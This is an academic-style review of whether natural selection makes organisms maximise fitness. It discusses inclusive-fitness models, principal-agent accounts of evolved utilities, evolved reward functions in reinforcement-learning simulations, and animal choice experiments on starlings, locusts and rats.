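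This is a utility function in a looser sense than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Alger and Weibull point out that *homo moralis* can violate their axioms when it randomises. In the game with the bonus, if the partner helps and κ is 1/2, helping is worth 1.8 and refusing 2.0. Under the axioms, a coin toss between them should be worth 1.9. It is worth only 1.8, because if the partner also tossed a coin, the two would both help only a quarter of the time. Without the bonus, the coin toss would be worth the average of the two choices.

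An observer could not always tell from a player's behaviour which utility it had. Without the bonus, a player who cares about its sibling behaves like one who cares only about its own payoff but imagines the sibling acting the same way. Adding a fixed amount to a player's utility whenever its partner helps would not change its choices either. Alger and Weibull say that their theory fits laboratory games in which people give money away or contribute to a common fund, but people who cared about others might do the same.

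### Relatives who stay close to home

Many animals settle near where they were born, so the neighbours they compete with for space are often relatives. *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?* (Lehmann, Alger and Weibull, 2015) models such a population as infinitely many patches, each with the same number of adults. Some of the young stay and others migrate, and they compete for the places of adults that have died. A strategy is uninvadable if every rare mutant using another strategy eventually dies out. The paper examines whether the uninvadable strategies are the ones individuals would choose in equilibrium if each were free to maximise some goal.

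One candidate goal is the textbook version of inclusive fitness, which is an individual's own fitness plus its neighbours' fitness weighted by relatedness. Another is the individual's own average fitness when some of its neighbours copy its strategy, with the probabilities of copying based on how often neighbours share an ancestor.

Both goals pass a simple test. At an uninvadable strategy, where strategies are numbers such as an amount of effort, a very small change in an individual's behaviour makes no difference to either goal, to a first approximation. But a slope of zero can mark a trough as well as a peak. In an example with two adults per patch, an individual's fertility depends on its own effort, x, and its neighbour's effort, y, through

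1 + αx − βxy − γx².

When α is 1, β is 2, γ is 0.01 and few of the young migrate, the level of effort that no mutant can invade is not an equilibrium for individuals who maximise the textbook version of inclusive fitness. When β is −1 and γ is 0.5, each individual's effort makes the other's more productive, and mutants can sometimes invade an equilibrium for such individuals.

Lehmann and colleagues also give conditions under which the match holds when only one strategy passes the slope test. The textbook goal matches selection if the effect of one individual's behaviour on fitness does not depend on what the others do, and if behaviour does not alter relatedness. The copying goal needs only the second condition. Behaviour can alter relatedness because a gene that affects survival or fertility also affects how many of its bearer's neighbours carry copies of it. If all the young migrate, neighbours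 are unrelated and both goals reduce to the individual's own fitness, which then matches selection in every game. If siblings interact before they all disperse, the formula used by Grafen and by Alger and Weibull works in every game, as long as selection does not change their relatedness.

Their most general positive theorem assumes weak selection, meaning that behaviour has only a small effect on fitness. It must act through fertility or survival, but not both, and must not affect migration. Individuals then behave as if they were maximising a weighted sum, however complicated the game. For two adults per patch, the sum is

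(1 − λ)(1 − r) · π(x, y) + (1 − λ)r · π(x, x) + λ(1 − r) · [π(x, y) − π(y, x)],

where λ measures how strongly neighbours compete for places. The first part is self-interest, and the second is what both would get if the neighbour acted likewise. The third is rivalry, because it rewards doing better than the neighbour.

If half of the young migrate and one adult in each patch dies at a time, r is 1/3 and λ is 1/7. Self-interest, acting likewise and rivalry then have weights in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. With no bonus, helping is worthwhile only if b is more than five times c. Without local competition, b would need to be only more than three times c. The threshold is higher here because the neighbour's extra young compete with the helper's own. An animal whose internal scale included its relatedness to a neighbour but not local competition would help too often.

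The theorem does not require an animal to choose each action freely. Lehmann and colleagues say the strategy could instead be a setting of the mechanism that produces actions, such as memory size, learning speed or an internal reward system. The as-if goal then describes what the reward system is good for, which could be quite different from the rewards themselves.

### What an organism could care about

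The version of Hamilton's rule that uses B and C also yields a utility that matches selection. This utility replaces b and c with B and C in the game without a bonus, and players value their own payoff plus r times their partner's. When nearly everyone helps, helping a helper scores 3.1 and refusing scores 3.3, which gives the correct difference of 0.2.

But the score of 3.3 includes 0.8 for a bonus that the player has given up by refusing to help. The 0.8 depends on the probability that a helper's partner also helps. The philosopher Johannes Martens asked why a non-helper should care about a benefit it does not receive, or about a probability that concerns only helpers.

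Paternotte replies that it is hard to say in advance what an agent can realistically care about. Economists already accept utilities that depend on what would have happened if the person had chosen differently, as in theories of regret. A number in a utility function can also express how strongly the agent cares about something else, without being something the agent cares about. For example, r is the weight given to a sibling's payoff. And since r is defined by the probabilities of meeting helpers, Paternotte thinks an objection to either statistic would apply equally to the other.

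He is right about regret, but relatedness (r) can stay at 1/2 while helping spreads or disappears. The probability that a helper meets another helper, however, is then 1/2 when helpers are rare and close to 1 when they are common. An animal with a fixed internal scale could have r built into that scale, but it would need some way of tracking how likely helpers are to meet each other.

Paternotte also doubts that Grafen's utility works in games with three actions. In his example, individuals with two copies of a cooperative allele cooperate fully, those with one copy cooperate less, and those with none do not cooperate. Full cooperation is always an equilibrium under Grafen's utility, but Paternotte argues that its evolutionary stability depends on relatedness. Yet under his own fitness formulas, a population of full cooperators is stable at every degree of relatedness. Relatedness changes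 only how common the allele must be before full cooperators do better than non-cooperators, and this threshold falls from one half when r is 0 to one third when r is 1/4. The threshold also shifts with relatedness in a two-action game where he accepts that equilibrium and evolutionary stability match, so the three-action example does not show that the utility fails.

Okasha and Martens assume that relatedness stays constant, and they leave open whether their result extends to larger groups, to populations divided into classes such as age groups, or to more realistic genetics. They think biologists have to work out from the dynamics of each case whether individuals maximise anything, and if so what.

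Okasha thinks that treating an organism as an agent can help explain why its behaviour evolved, provided a suitable measure of fitness replaces utility. Expected offspring number was not suitable for plants that shared the same weather, and neither an individual's own payoff nor the simple weighted sum is suitable for relatives whose efforts interact.

### The defence of inclusive fitness

Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that inclusive fitness is hard to define in a fully general model. They reject the simple weighted sum as a test of the theory, because Hamilton's definition excludes the effects of others on the individual and so avoids double counting. This correction is fair, but it does not supply a better number for the game with the bonus, where they acknowledge that it is unclear how much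 of the 0.8 each player is responsible for.

They also argue that Grafen's 1979 utility is just the average number of offspring under another name, which is why it predicts which genes spread. They think it cannot be what an organism seems designed to maximise, because it depends on the partners' genes, which the organism does not control. Lack of control alone is not a convincing objection, since a foraging bird's success also depends on hawks it does not control. A better objection is that the formula raises a nestling's payoff for helping as though its help sometimes caused its sibling to help, which it does not.

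Their practical case is stronger. Under inclusive fitness, an animal should exchange its own offspring for a relative's at the rate r. A biologist can use this rule to predict how much food a cub should leave for its sibling, and can test the prediction without knowing which genes are involved or how common they are. Average offspring number is harder to use, because she can't calculate it without knowing what kinds of partner the animal is likely to have.

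Lehmann and Rousset (2020), in *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?*, support a limited version of the claim that individuals do so. They find that, in populations divided into classes such as queens and workers, an uninvadable strategy maximises a form of inclusive fitness in each class. But this quantity is a property of all the bearers of a gene in that class together, and it depends on events in earlier generations that no individual controls. Each individual can be said to maximise its own inclusive fitness only as an approximation, when selection is weak enough for those events to be ignored.

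Selection can be weak in two ways, and the simple weighted sum agrees with selection in only one of them. It still fails when behaviour has little effect on fitness, because all the payoffs in the game with the bonus shrink by the same factor. If they are divided by 100, the player still prefers to help, by 0.027 to 0.025, while selection still favours refusing, by 0.020 to 0.018.

Mutations may instead change behaviour only slightly. Suppose that everyone helps and a rare type appears that helps 90 per cent of the time, with each individual deciding at random. It earns about 1.78, less than the helpers' 1.8, so it dies out, as the weighted sum predicts. Any other type that helps more than half the time, but not always, also dies out. A population that changed only by small steps would therefore keep helping, as though its members valued their partners' offspring half as much as their own,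 until a mutation made its bearers help less than half the time.

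## Models in which selection designs desires

An animal can inherit a liking for sweetness that makes it look for fruit, but it can't inherit knowledge of where this year's fruit is. Economists describe this division of labour with the principal-agent model, which they developed for cases such as an owner hiring a manager. The owner wants profit but doesn't know the daily facts of the business, so she writes a contract under which the manager gains most by doing what she would do if she knew what he knows. In the evolutionary version, natural selection is the owner, the animal is the manager, and the contract is an inherited utility function. The animal uses what it knows about its surroundings to maximise that function.

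Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, describe evolution as designing utility functions but warn that it does not literally solve a design problem. Individuals inherit different utility functions, which lead them to choose differently, and the type whose choices give the highest expected fitness comes to dominate the population. A modeller can therefore look for the utility function that gives the highest expected fitness within the animal's limitations. This shortcut assumes that a type's fitness does not depend on how common other types are, so it does not cover games between relatives and some kinds of crowding.

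### Why inherit a utility function

An animal could inherit a list of actions instead of a utility function, but Robson argued in 2001 that a utility function is useful because animals meet situations their ancestors did not. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) point out in *Information, evolution and utility* that if the best action never changed, selection could simply attach a reward to it.

Suppose an animal can gather nuts, which brings a full meal on some days and nothing on others, or dig for roots, which always brings half a meal. A full meal adds 3 units to its expected offspring, half a meal adds 2 and no meal adds none. Gathering is better wherever it succeeds on more than two days in three. The success rate differs between valleys and changes faster than the population can evolve, so an animal born to gather nuts would go hungry in many valleys. An animal born with utilities of 3 for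 a full meal, 2 for half a meal and 0 for none can choose the better food in each valley by learning how often gathering succeeds there.

In this ideal case, the animal's utilities equal its expected number of offspring, so the numerical claim is true. Robson and Samuelson's model gives the same result when the animal has no limitations.

But an animal that knew how meals lead to offspring would not need to value meals. Samuelson and Swinkels show that it would do strictly better by valuing offspring alone than by also having a liking for food or sex. Robson's explanation for why animals value meals, which they summarise, is that offspring are too few to learn from. They also cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2 per cent of the time. A person who found only births rewarding would wait through 50 encounters, on average, for one reward, and could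 hardly tell which of the preceding months' meals had helped. A person who also found meals rewarding would get feedback every day.

### Animals that misjudge consequences

Samuelson and Swinkels add a different reason, which is that animals misjudge what their actions lead to. In their model, an animal decides whether to accept an option, such as eating some food. It survives to breed with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't. It receives a signal about each probability and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. Surviving is worth 1 to the animal, dying is worth 0, and the act of eating is worth y. It therefore eats if

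y + (estimated p) > (estimated q).

One of the paper's examples shows how a taste for eating can help. The value of p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal knows it exactly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of it is a pure guess, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without any taste for eating, the animal survives 50 per cent of the time. Setting the strength of the taste, y, to its best value of 1/3 raises survival to 52.5 per cent, and perfect knowledge would raise it to 55.6 per cent. The taste sometimes makes the animal eat when it shouldn't, but more often it prevents a mistaken refusal.

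In general, the best y satisfies

E[p − q | estimated advantage of eating = −y] = 0,

which means that the animal should be indifferent exactly when eating makes no difference on average. If it judges such borderline cases correctly, y should be zero, however much food matters to survival. An animal that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship.

The strength of a liking therefore does not measure the importance of the thing liked, and the liking need not correct the animal's average error. Suppose the true advantage of eating is, on average, 0.1 plus half of the animal's estimate. When the animal estimates an advantage of 0.6, the true advantage averages 0.4, so the animal overestimates it. When the animal estimates no advantage, the true advantage still averages 0.1, and the best y is 0.2. If most of its estimates are around 0.6, the animal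 usually overrates food and still does better with an added taste for it. Luis Rayo and Arthur Robson reached a similar conclusion in a separate model, where the strength of an evolved preference depends on how little the individual knows about a thing's significance.

All this assumes that selection cannot simply improve the animal's beliefs. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that tastes are much easier to adjust. If animals that like carrots slightly more leave more offspring, the liking spreads, even though the animals know nothing about vitamin A. Building in that knowledge would take far more trial and error. They concede that a single rule for interpreting every signal is unrealistic, but their argument needs only the weaker assumption that an animal has fewer ways of forming beliefs than kinds of situation to judge, which is hard to doubt.

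### The steak within reach

The same model can explain why people want something more when it is in front of them. An animal may judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well, because it can learn about them from recent experience. It may misjudge the value of eating, because several years of plenty do not show that famine will never return. Suppose the best push towards eating is 0.1 for a steak that the animal must hunt and 0.4 for one within reach. A single pleasure in steak cannot have both values, but eating steak could bring a pleasure of 0.1 and leaving an available steak uneaten could bring a displeasure of 0.3. An animal deciding whether to hunt would feel only the prospect of the pleasure, since there is no steak yet to leave uneaten, while one with a steak within reach would feel both, for a total push of 0.4.

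An animal that turns down the available steak is then 0.3 worse off by its own scale than if it had never seen it, although its chance of survival is the same either way, so the scale no longer matches fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels think this is why people put the cashews away before dinner. They think the resulting inner conflict would be useful even in the environment where it evolved, so they do not regard it as an error or a sign that the environment has changed. The everyday examples illustrate the idea well, but they are weak evidence for it, because people might hide the cashews simply because they forget about food they cannot see.

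### Happiness with a limited range

Rayo and the economist Gary Becker proposed another limitation in 2007, which Robson and Samuelson base their own model on. Feelings cannot be infinitely strong because they depend on physical processes in the brain. Robson and Samuelson cite experiments in which stronger electrical stimulation increased the response of neurons in the brain's pleasure centres only up to a certain level. This limited range becomes a problem if the animal also confuses options whose utilities are very close. Otherwise, any scale of utilities could be shrunk to fit the range.

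Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and an animal cannot distinguish options whose happiness differs by less than 0.05. Its possible results run from 0 to 100 units of fitness. If happiness rises evenly over that range, a difference of 4 units changes happiness by only 0.04, which the animal cannot detect. But suppose in a poor season all its options lie between 40 and 60. If happiness is 0 at 40 and 1 at 60 and rises evenly between them, the same 4 units change happiness by 0.2, and the animal chooses correctly.

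In a good season, when every option lies between 60 and 80, this scale gives them all the highest possible happiness, so it cannot distinguish between them. The steep part of the scale must move up with the options. A result of 60 then brings the greatest happiness in the poor season and the least in the good one. Within each season the animal still prefers more fitness to less, so the behavioural claim holds. But its happiness does not match fitness across seasons, so an observer who compared the happiness of two animals would learn little about which had better prospects.

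Robson and Samuelson examine a case in which one decision affects the next. They distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which the person feels afterwards. Suppose an animal can work hard in its first year and gain 50 units of fitness, or do little and gain 30. In the second year it can add between 0 and 20 more, and typically adds 10. The table shows utility scales that make its decisions easy to get right in each year.

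| First-year choice | Typical total | Happiness it expects (scale from 30 to 70) | Happiness it later feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do little | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 (scale from 30 to 50) |
| Work hard | 60 | 0.75 | 0.5 (scale from 50 to 70) |

The animal works because it expects to become much happier, but it ends up no happier. If it had foreseen that it would adjust to its new circumstances, it would have had no reason to work. Selection therefore favours an animal that adjusts but does not expect to.

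Robson and Samuelson relate this to a finding by the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman. People who think about living in California expect to be happier there because of the weather, but Californians are no happier than other people. The model predicts this pattern, but another possible explanation is that people asked about California think too much about the sunshine.

If the theory is right, economists have a reason not to treat either utility as the final measure of a person's welfare. Schkade and Kahneman's work suggests that people should learn to predict their feelings and choose accordingly. In the example, an animal that followed this advice would stop working and lose 20 units of fitness, without becoming any less happy.

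### Evolving a signal to learn from

These models assume that animals maximise their utility, but don't explain how the animals learn to do so. Computer scientists have studied this problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to increase the long-run total of a numerical reward. An engineer normally writes the reward function, but in the simulations that follow, the reward function, or something like it, evolves.

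*Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) describes an early example by David Ackley and Michael Littman. Their agents inherited two neural networks, one that chose actions and another that evaluated the results and trained the first. The evaluating network received direct readings of the agent's health and energy, which determined whether it died or reproduced. Batali and Grundy considered this too easy. They gave their own agents only a binary code for the current situation and no information about how it affected fitness, so any useful evaluation had to evolve.

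The simulations ran several kinds of agent in three small worlds, each with 16 situations and four actions. Each population had 60 agents, and fitter agents left more descendants. The table compares agents that had only inherited responses with agents that could also learn from an inherited evaluating network. The scores are average fitness per action after 200 generations, and the learners went through all the situations 100 times. The last column gives the correlation between the learning agents' evaluations and fitness.

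| World | Inherited responses only | With learning | Correlation of evaluation with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.685 | 0.598 | about 0.25 |
| Mod-inc | 0.447 | 0.461 | about 0.4 |
| Small-world | 0.441 | 0.576 | just over 0.7 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world. Agents born with good responses do well from the start, without the harmful early mistakes that agents make while learning. Even in small-world the match with fitness was far from perfect, and Batali and Grundy report that the distortions often improved behaviour.

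The rules of small-world suggest one reason why even the best evaluations can differ from fitness. Each action moves the agent one, two or three places around a ring of 16. Every fourth place adds 1 to fitness, the next place subtracts 1, and the other two are neutral. An agent in a good place cannot reach another good place in one move, so its best move is to a neutral place. From anywhere else it can reach a good place, so moving to a neutral place is a mistake. But these agents learn only whether the evaluation of the new place is above or below 0.5. A two-valued signal cannot represent three levels of fitness, so even the best one must distort them.

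Some agents in the study learned to predict the evaluation of each action and chose the action with the best predicted evaluation. When they inherited their starting predictions, the correlation between evaluation and fitness was barely above zero in two of the worlds. In a further experiment, Batali and Grundy gave each newborn random starting predictions instead. The evolved evaluations then followed fitness more closely, though the agents performed worse. Without inherited predictions, the agents depended entirely on learning, so accurate evaluations mattered more.

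Over many generations, habits that agents once had to learn can also become innate. In one small-world simulation, untrained agents in generation 400 did better than trained agents in generation 20. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes a related process, in which evolution allows learning to draw on more and more information other than reward, until a species relies much less on reward. In both cases, behaviour may come to serve fitness better while the evaluating signal influences it less.

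### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned the search for a good reward function into a precise problem. One specifies an agent A, with its way of learning and its limitations, a set of environments it might be born into, a set of possible reward functions, and a measure of fitness F. An agent with reward function r lives in environment E and produces a life history h. The optimal reward function is

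r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

averaged over environments and chance events. During its life the agent tries to maximise r, and F never reaches it except through the choice of r.

A fitness-based reward function rewards the agent directly for fitness, for example with one point for each child and nothing otherwise. The optimal reward function can never do worse than the fitness-based one, because the fitness-based one is among the candidates. Whether the optimal function does better depends on the agent and the environments, and measuring any improvement requires experiments.

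The clearest result comes from a simulated bird that forages on a grid of nine squares arranged as three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The bird's fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps. It cannot see a worm until it reaches the worm's square. The bird builds a model of the world and plans perfectly within it, but the model predicts only from what the bird can sense now, so the bird doesn't take into account which corridor it has just eaten in.

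Each possible reward was a weighted sum of eating and novelty. Novelty was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Singh and colleagues averaged the results over 200 environments.

| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
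| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that cared only about eating usually got stuck, because its model made it expect food where it had found food before. A bird that moved at random was more than 50 times as successful. The bird with the best reward function ate the most, and it valued looking in new places far more than eating. An action it had not taken for ten steps brought a reward of about 0.89, six times as much as a worm.

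In another experiment, food lay in two boxes placed in corners of a larger grid. The agent had to find a closed box, open it and eat at once, before the food escaped. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded eating and also gave a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for a box that had just been opened. In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The agent could gain no fitness in that time, but the best reward function still made opening boxes preferable to any other action. The agent therefore learned where the boxes were and how to open them before food arrived. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents neglected to eat.

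*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a related experiment with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best of 3,240 reward functions gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was only hungry. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but the penalty had to be about the right size, because agents that liked water too much kept drinking and missed meals.

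The search also barely constrained some of the reward values. The best reward function gave 1.0 for having just eaten if the agent was thirsty and 0.5 if it was not. No agent could act on this apparently strong preference for eating while thirsty, because agents could eat only when they were not thirsty, and then became thirsty with probability 0.1. A meal was therefore worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.55 on average, and an agent that got 0.55 for every meal would have had the same reason to eat. We could learn nothing about fitness from the difference, just as with the winter bird's dread of hawks.

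### Zero as a starting expectation

The zero point of the scale matters in both of these grid experiments, unlike in ordinary utility theory. Fitness-based rewards worked much better when they gave a hungry agent slightly less than zero rather than exactly zero.

The agents started life expecting roughly zero reward from every action. If each step without food gives a reward of −0.01, every action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so untried actions look better and the agent explores. If those steps give zero reward, the agent lacks this reason to explore. Zero therefore reflects the agent's initial expectations. An animal that learned in a similar way would have a use for a point where good turns into bad, but that point would depend on its initial expectations and have no special connection with replacement-level fitness.

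### When rewarding fitness is enough

Singh and colleagues describe the conditions under which a simple fitness-based reward would eventually produce the best behaviour. The environment must stay the same, the agent must live long enough to finish learning, its senses must give it the information it needs, and its learning method must reliably find the best policy. Even then, another reward function may give the agent higher fitness over its lifetime by making it learn faster.

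Only an extra reward that permanently changes the foraging bird's goal can help it. Within its faulty model, the bird already plans perfectly for the fitness-based reward, and that plan leaves it hungry. The empty boxes also require a lasting reward, because the agent must go on opening them for 10,000 steps before the habit benefits it. So in neither case is the extra reward only a training aid that stops mattering once an animal has learned what helps it reproduce, as someone who identifies values with fitness might argue. That description fits what engineers call shaping rewards, which speed up learning without changing which policy is best, and whose effect fades as the agent gains experience.

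Some evidence suggests that animals have lasting rewards of this sort. Singh and colleagues mention hungry rats that under certain conditions explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and monkeys that press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned it by association with food. These findings count against theories in which every reward comes from relieving a bodily need. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) favours theories that derive reward from keeping the body's essential variables within safe limits. Such theories fit hunger and thirst well, but it is not obvious that a monkey looking out of a window is correcting any such variable.

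### Newer work on evolved rewards

Singh and colleagues chose what counted as fitness in their experiments. In later simulations, fitness often depends on births and deaths instead, so no one has to define a fitness score. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), agents inherit weights for different rewards and learn from the weighted rewards during their lives. They die when their energy runs out, or by chance with a probability that depends on their age and energy.

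In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2024) goes further by letting simulated parents pass on rewards that their own experience has changed. Offspring inherit a value for each kind of reward and an expectation of how much of it they will get. The population gave up a harmful behaviour that it had at first found rewarding, and it responded appropriately to new objects. This shows that rewards can adapt to changing conditions without an outside designer. Genes do not normally transmit what a parent learned to like, so the model is weaker evidence about genetic evolution and a closer parallel to human traditions.

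Other researchers try to reward fitness itself. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a reward function as aligned with evolution if maximising it also maximises the agent's fitness. This definition concerns only the behaviour that maximises the reward, so a reward can meet it without equalling fitness. When several agents learn and evolve together, the aligned reward keeps changing, because each agent's fitness depends on what the others do.

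*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewards that count living copies of an agent's genes, with other agents counted according to their genetic similarity. One version rewards every copy alive at each moment. Another adds reward for each birth and subtracts it for each death, so it rewards the change in the number of copies. The two versions can rank strategies differently. Suppose two strategies both start with 5 copies. Over the next three moments, the first has 12, 12 and 12 copies, and the second has 6, 8 and 14. The first strategy scores higher if the reward counts copies (36 against 28), but the second scores higher if it counts changes (9 against 7). An engineer who wants to reward fitness directly still has to choose how to measure it.

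Evolved rewards can also fail outside the conditions that selected them. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tests whether a reward function found by automatic search works on a new task and whether agents can exploit it in a way that was impossible during the search. It also describes an earlier experiment that gave a curious agent a television and let it change the channel. The agent learned much more slowly, though it sometimes still reached its goal. New experiences led the foraging bird to worms, but a television provides novelty without any such benefit, much as artificial sweeteners provide sweetness without calories.

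### Serving fitness without equalling it

These results count against the numerical claim but give some support to the behavioural one. Samuelson and Swinkels's animal chooses more like a fitness maximiser when it has a taste for eating than when it values survival alone. The foraging bird eats almost 400 times as many worms when worms are not the only thing it values. In both cases, values that differ from fitness produce fitter behaviour than values that match it, because they make up for something the animal gets wrong.

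A learning agent has a reward function, but it also forms a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. The value function resembles reproductive value, since both measure future prospects. The two match if the reward is fitness-based and the agent has learned perfectly, with no extra discounting of later rewards. But a value function only adds up expected rewards, so most of what the successful foraging bird anticipates is novelty, and the bird that anticipated only worms got stuck.

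A better defence treats fitness as the ideal that an animal's internal scale approaches as its mistakes disappear. Samuelson and Swinkels's result supports this defence, because an animal that judges its situation correctly needs no extra tastes. The list of conditions under which a fitness-based reward is enough also supports it. The defence fails in Robson and Samuelson's model, where decision utility and experienced utility can differ even when the animal confuses only options that are extremely close. The difference disappears if the animal makes no mistakes, but it does not shrink steadily towards zero as mistakes become rarer.

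These models do not establish how far the values of real animals differ from fitness. Each model assumes a particular limitation and derives the distortion that would best compensate for it, so a different assumption would give a different distortion. The models also use simple stand-ins for fitness, such as worms eaten. Still, in all of them the best internal scale depends on the animal's mind as well as its circumstances. Two species of bird could live in the same corridors, eat the same worms and gain the same fitness from each worm. If one remembered where it had just eaten and the other did not, only the forgetful species would need a love of novelty.

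## Experiments on how animals value options

Modellers can work out which values would suit an imaginary animal, but they need experiments to learn what real animals value. Experimenters usually control what an animal experiences and then let it choose. Such experiments have found that animals prefer a food they encountered when hungry to an equally good one they encountered when better fed.

*Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings* describes the basic experiment. Twelve wild-caught European starlings learned to get food by pecking two keys of different colours, which appeared in separate sessions. They used one key after going without food and the other after eating. Both keys gave the same food, and each bird earned the same number of rewards from each. When the experimenters offered the two keys together, the birds significantly preferred the one they had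 used when hungrier.

In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik report that starlings preferred the food source they associated with greater hunger, however hungry they were during the test. Hunger at the moment of choice therefore does not explain the preference. When Pompilio and Kacelnik made one source slower to deliver food than the other, starlings could still prefer the slower one if they had been hungry when they encountered it earlier.

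*Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006) reports an experiment in which Spence Behmer, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik gave locusts peppermint-flavoured grass when the locusts were hungry and lemon-flavoured grass when they were less hungry. The locusts later preferred the peppermint grass. The preference reversed when the researchers swapped the flavours, so the locusts did not simply like peppermint. Kacelnik calls the mechanism state-dependent valuation, because what an animal learns about a food depends on the animal's condition at the time as well as on the food.

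### Why hunger might affect memory

An option's reproductive value at the moment of choice depends on what it will provide and on the animal's present state, not on how hungry the animal was last week. A starling that prefers to wait longer for the same food wastes time it could spend feeding, so its preference seems to conflict with its fitness.

An animal could make this mistake even with a perfectly accurate memory. A second unit of food greatly improved the winter bird's chance of survival, while a third was worth nothing. Suppose a bird remembered each source by how much its food had increased the bird's reproductive value. Every memory would be correct, but the bird would overrate the source it had used when hungry, because it would treat the food's past value as its current value.

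In 2012 McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston argued that selection can favour state-dependent valuation when the environment is changing and uncertain. For example, a bird might remember a single number for each of two food sources. Source A always gives 3 units of food a day, while source B gives 6 in good spells and 1 in bad spells, and the two are equally common. The bird can live on either source in a good spell, but it needs 2 units a day to survive a bad one. If it remembers the average amount of food, it prefers B, by 3.5 to 3, and starves in the next bad spell. If hunger makes it give food double weight in bad spells, A scores (2 × 3 + 3)/2 = 4.5 and B scores (2 × 1 + 6)/2 = 4, so it chooses A and survives.

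In a laboratory, a bird would meet one key only when hungry and another only when fed, and it would value meals from the first key twice as highly as identical meals from the second. In the wild, it would usually meet each food source both when hungry and when fed, and the double counting would help it.

This makes state-dependent valuation look less like a defect, but it does not show that the ancestors of starlings and locusts lived in environments where it would have helped them. The example also assumes that the bird can store only one number for each source. A bird that kept separate records for good and bad periods, and could tell which it was in, would do even better.

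Changes in hunger can also make an animal's choices look irrational. Economists call preferences rational when they are consistent across contexts, and some animals appear to fail this test. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) traces such failures in starlings to the birds' energy reserves. An experimenter can describe options to a person, but a starling has to learn about them by eating. Changing the options can therefore change how hungry the bird is, and its preferences will then seem inconsistent even if they depend consistently on its hunger.

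### Taste and brain stimulation

The starlings chose between two sources of the same food, but most choices in nature are between different kinds of good, which an animal may not value on one internal scale. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, describes experiments by Shizgal and Conover in which rats chose between a rewarding taste and electrical stimulation of the brain. When choosing one reward, the rats took account of giving up the other. They also valued the two together at roughly the sum of their separate values. For example, if the taste is worth 3 to a rat and the stimulation 4, the rat should choose an alternative worth 6 over either one alone, but choose the two together over the alternative.

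Rats traded off brain stimulation against taste rewards, and Shizgal and Conover inferred that the brain represents all competing rewards on a single dimension. This is evidence that the kind of quantity the numerical claim requires exists, but not that it is fitness, because brain stimulation does not feed a rat or help it breed.

Spurrett calls the biologists' common currency an "ultimate currency", and a currency that the animal itself uses to select its actions a "proximal currency". Giant sea slugs make at least one useful distinction without a proximal currency. They eat almost any animal matter they run into, including other slugs' eggs, but they don't eat their own eggs while laying them, because a laying slug releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. This serves the slug's fitness without the slug weighing food against offspring.

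Many bird species lay clutches close to the size that would give them the most offspring over a lifetime, but there is little reason to think a reward would get a bird to lay another egg.

An animal has only one body, so the different systems that might control it must compete at some common point. A simple override can settle this competition without comparing values, as in the sea slug, so the competition alone doesn't show that an animal has a proximal currency. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, gives a better evolutionary argument for one. Actions differ in the energy, water and time they use, the danger they involve, and the benefits they bring. An animal with many possible actions in a complex environment could use its abilities more efficiently if it represented the expected value of each action. But producing and using such representations takes resources, and Spurrett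 thinks no organism has a complete and consistent set. An animal might have detailed preferences among foods, for instance, but switch between feeding and other activities by some other means.

### Choosing without computing value

Hayden and Niv argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that brains usually choose without computing the values of the options. They define a value as a single number for an item's worth that does not depend on the alternatives and is expressed in a common currency, meaning units that apply to every kind of good. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers when it needs to.

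People choosing a flat could give each one an overall score, or they could compare rents first and consider size only if the rents were similar. Laboratory studies suggest that people prefer to compare options one feature at a time, which would be an odd way to calculate overall scores. When a honeybee swarm chooses a new home, the possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and shelter from the wind. Each scout checks only three or four of these, not very accurately, and signals to the others if the site seems good. Sites with some support attract more, until one is chosen. Better sites get more support, so an observer might take support for a measure of value, although no bee has worked out what any site is worth.

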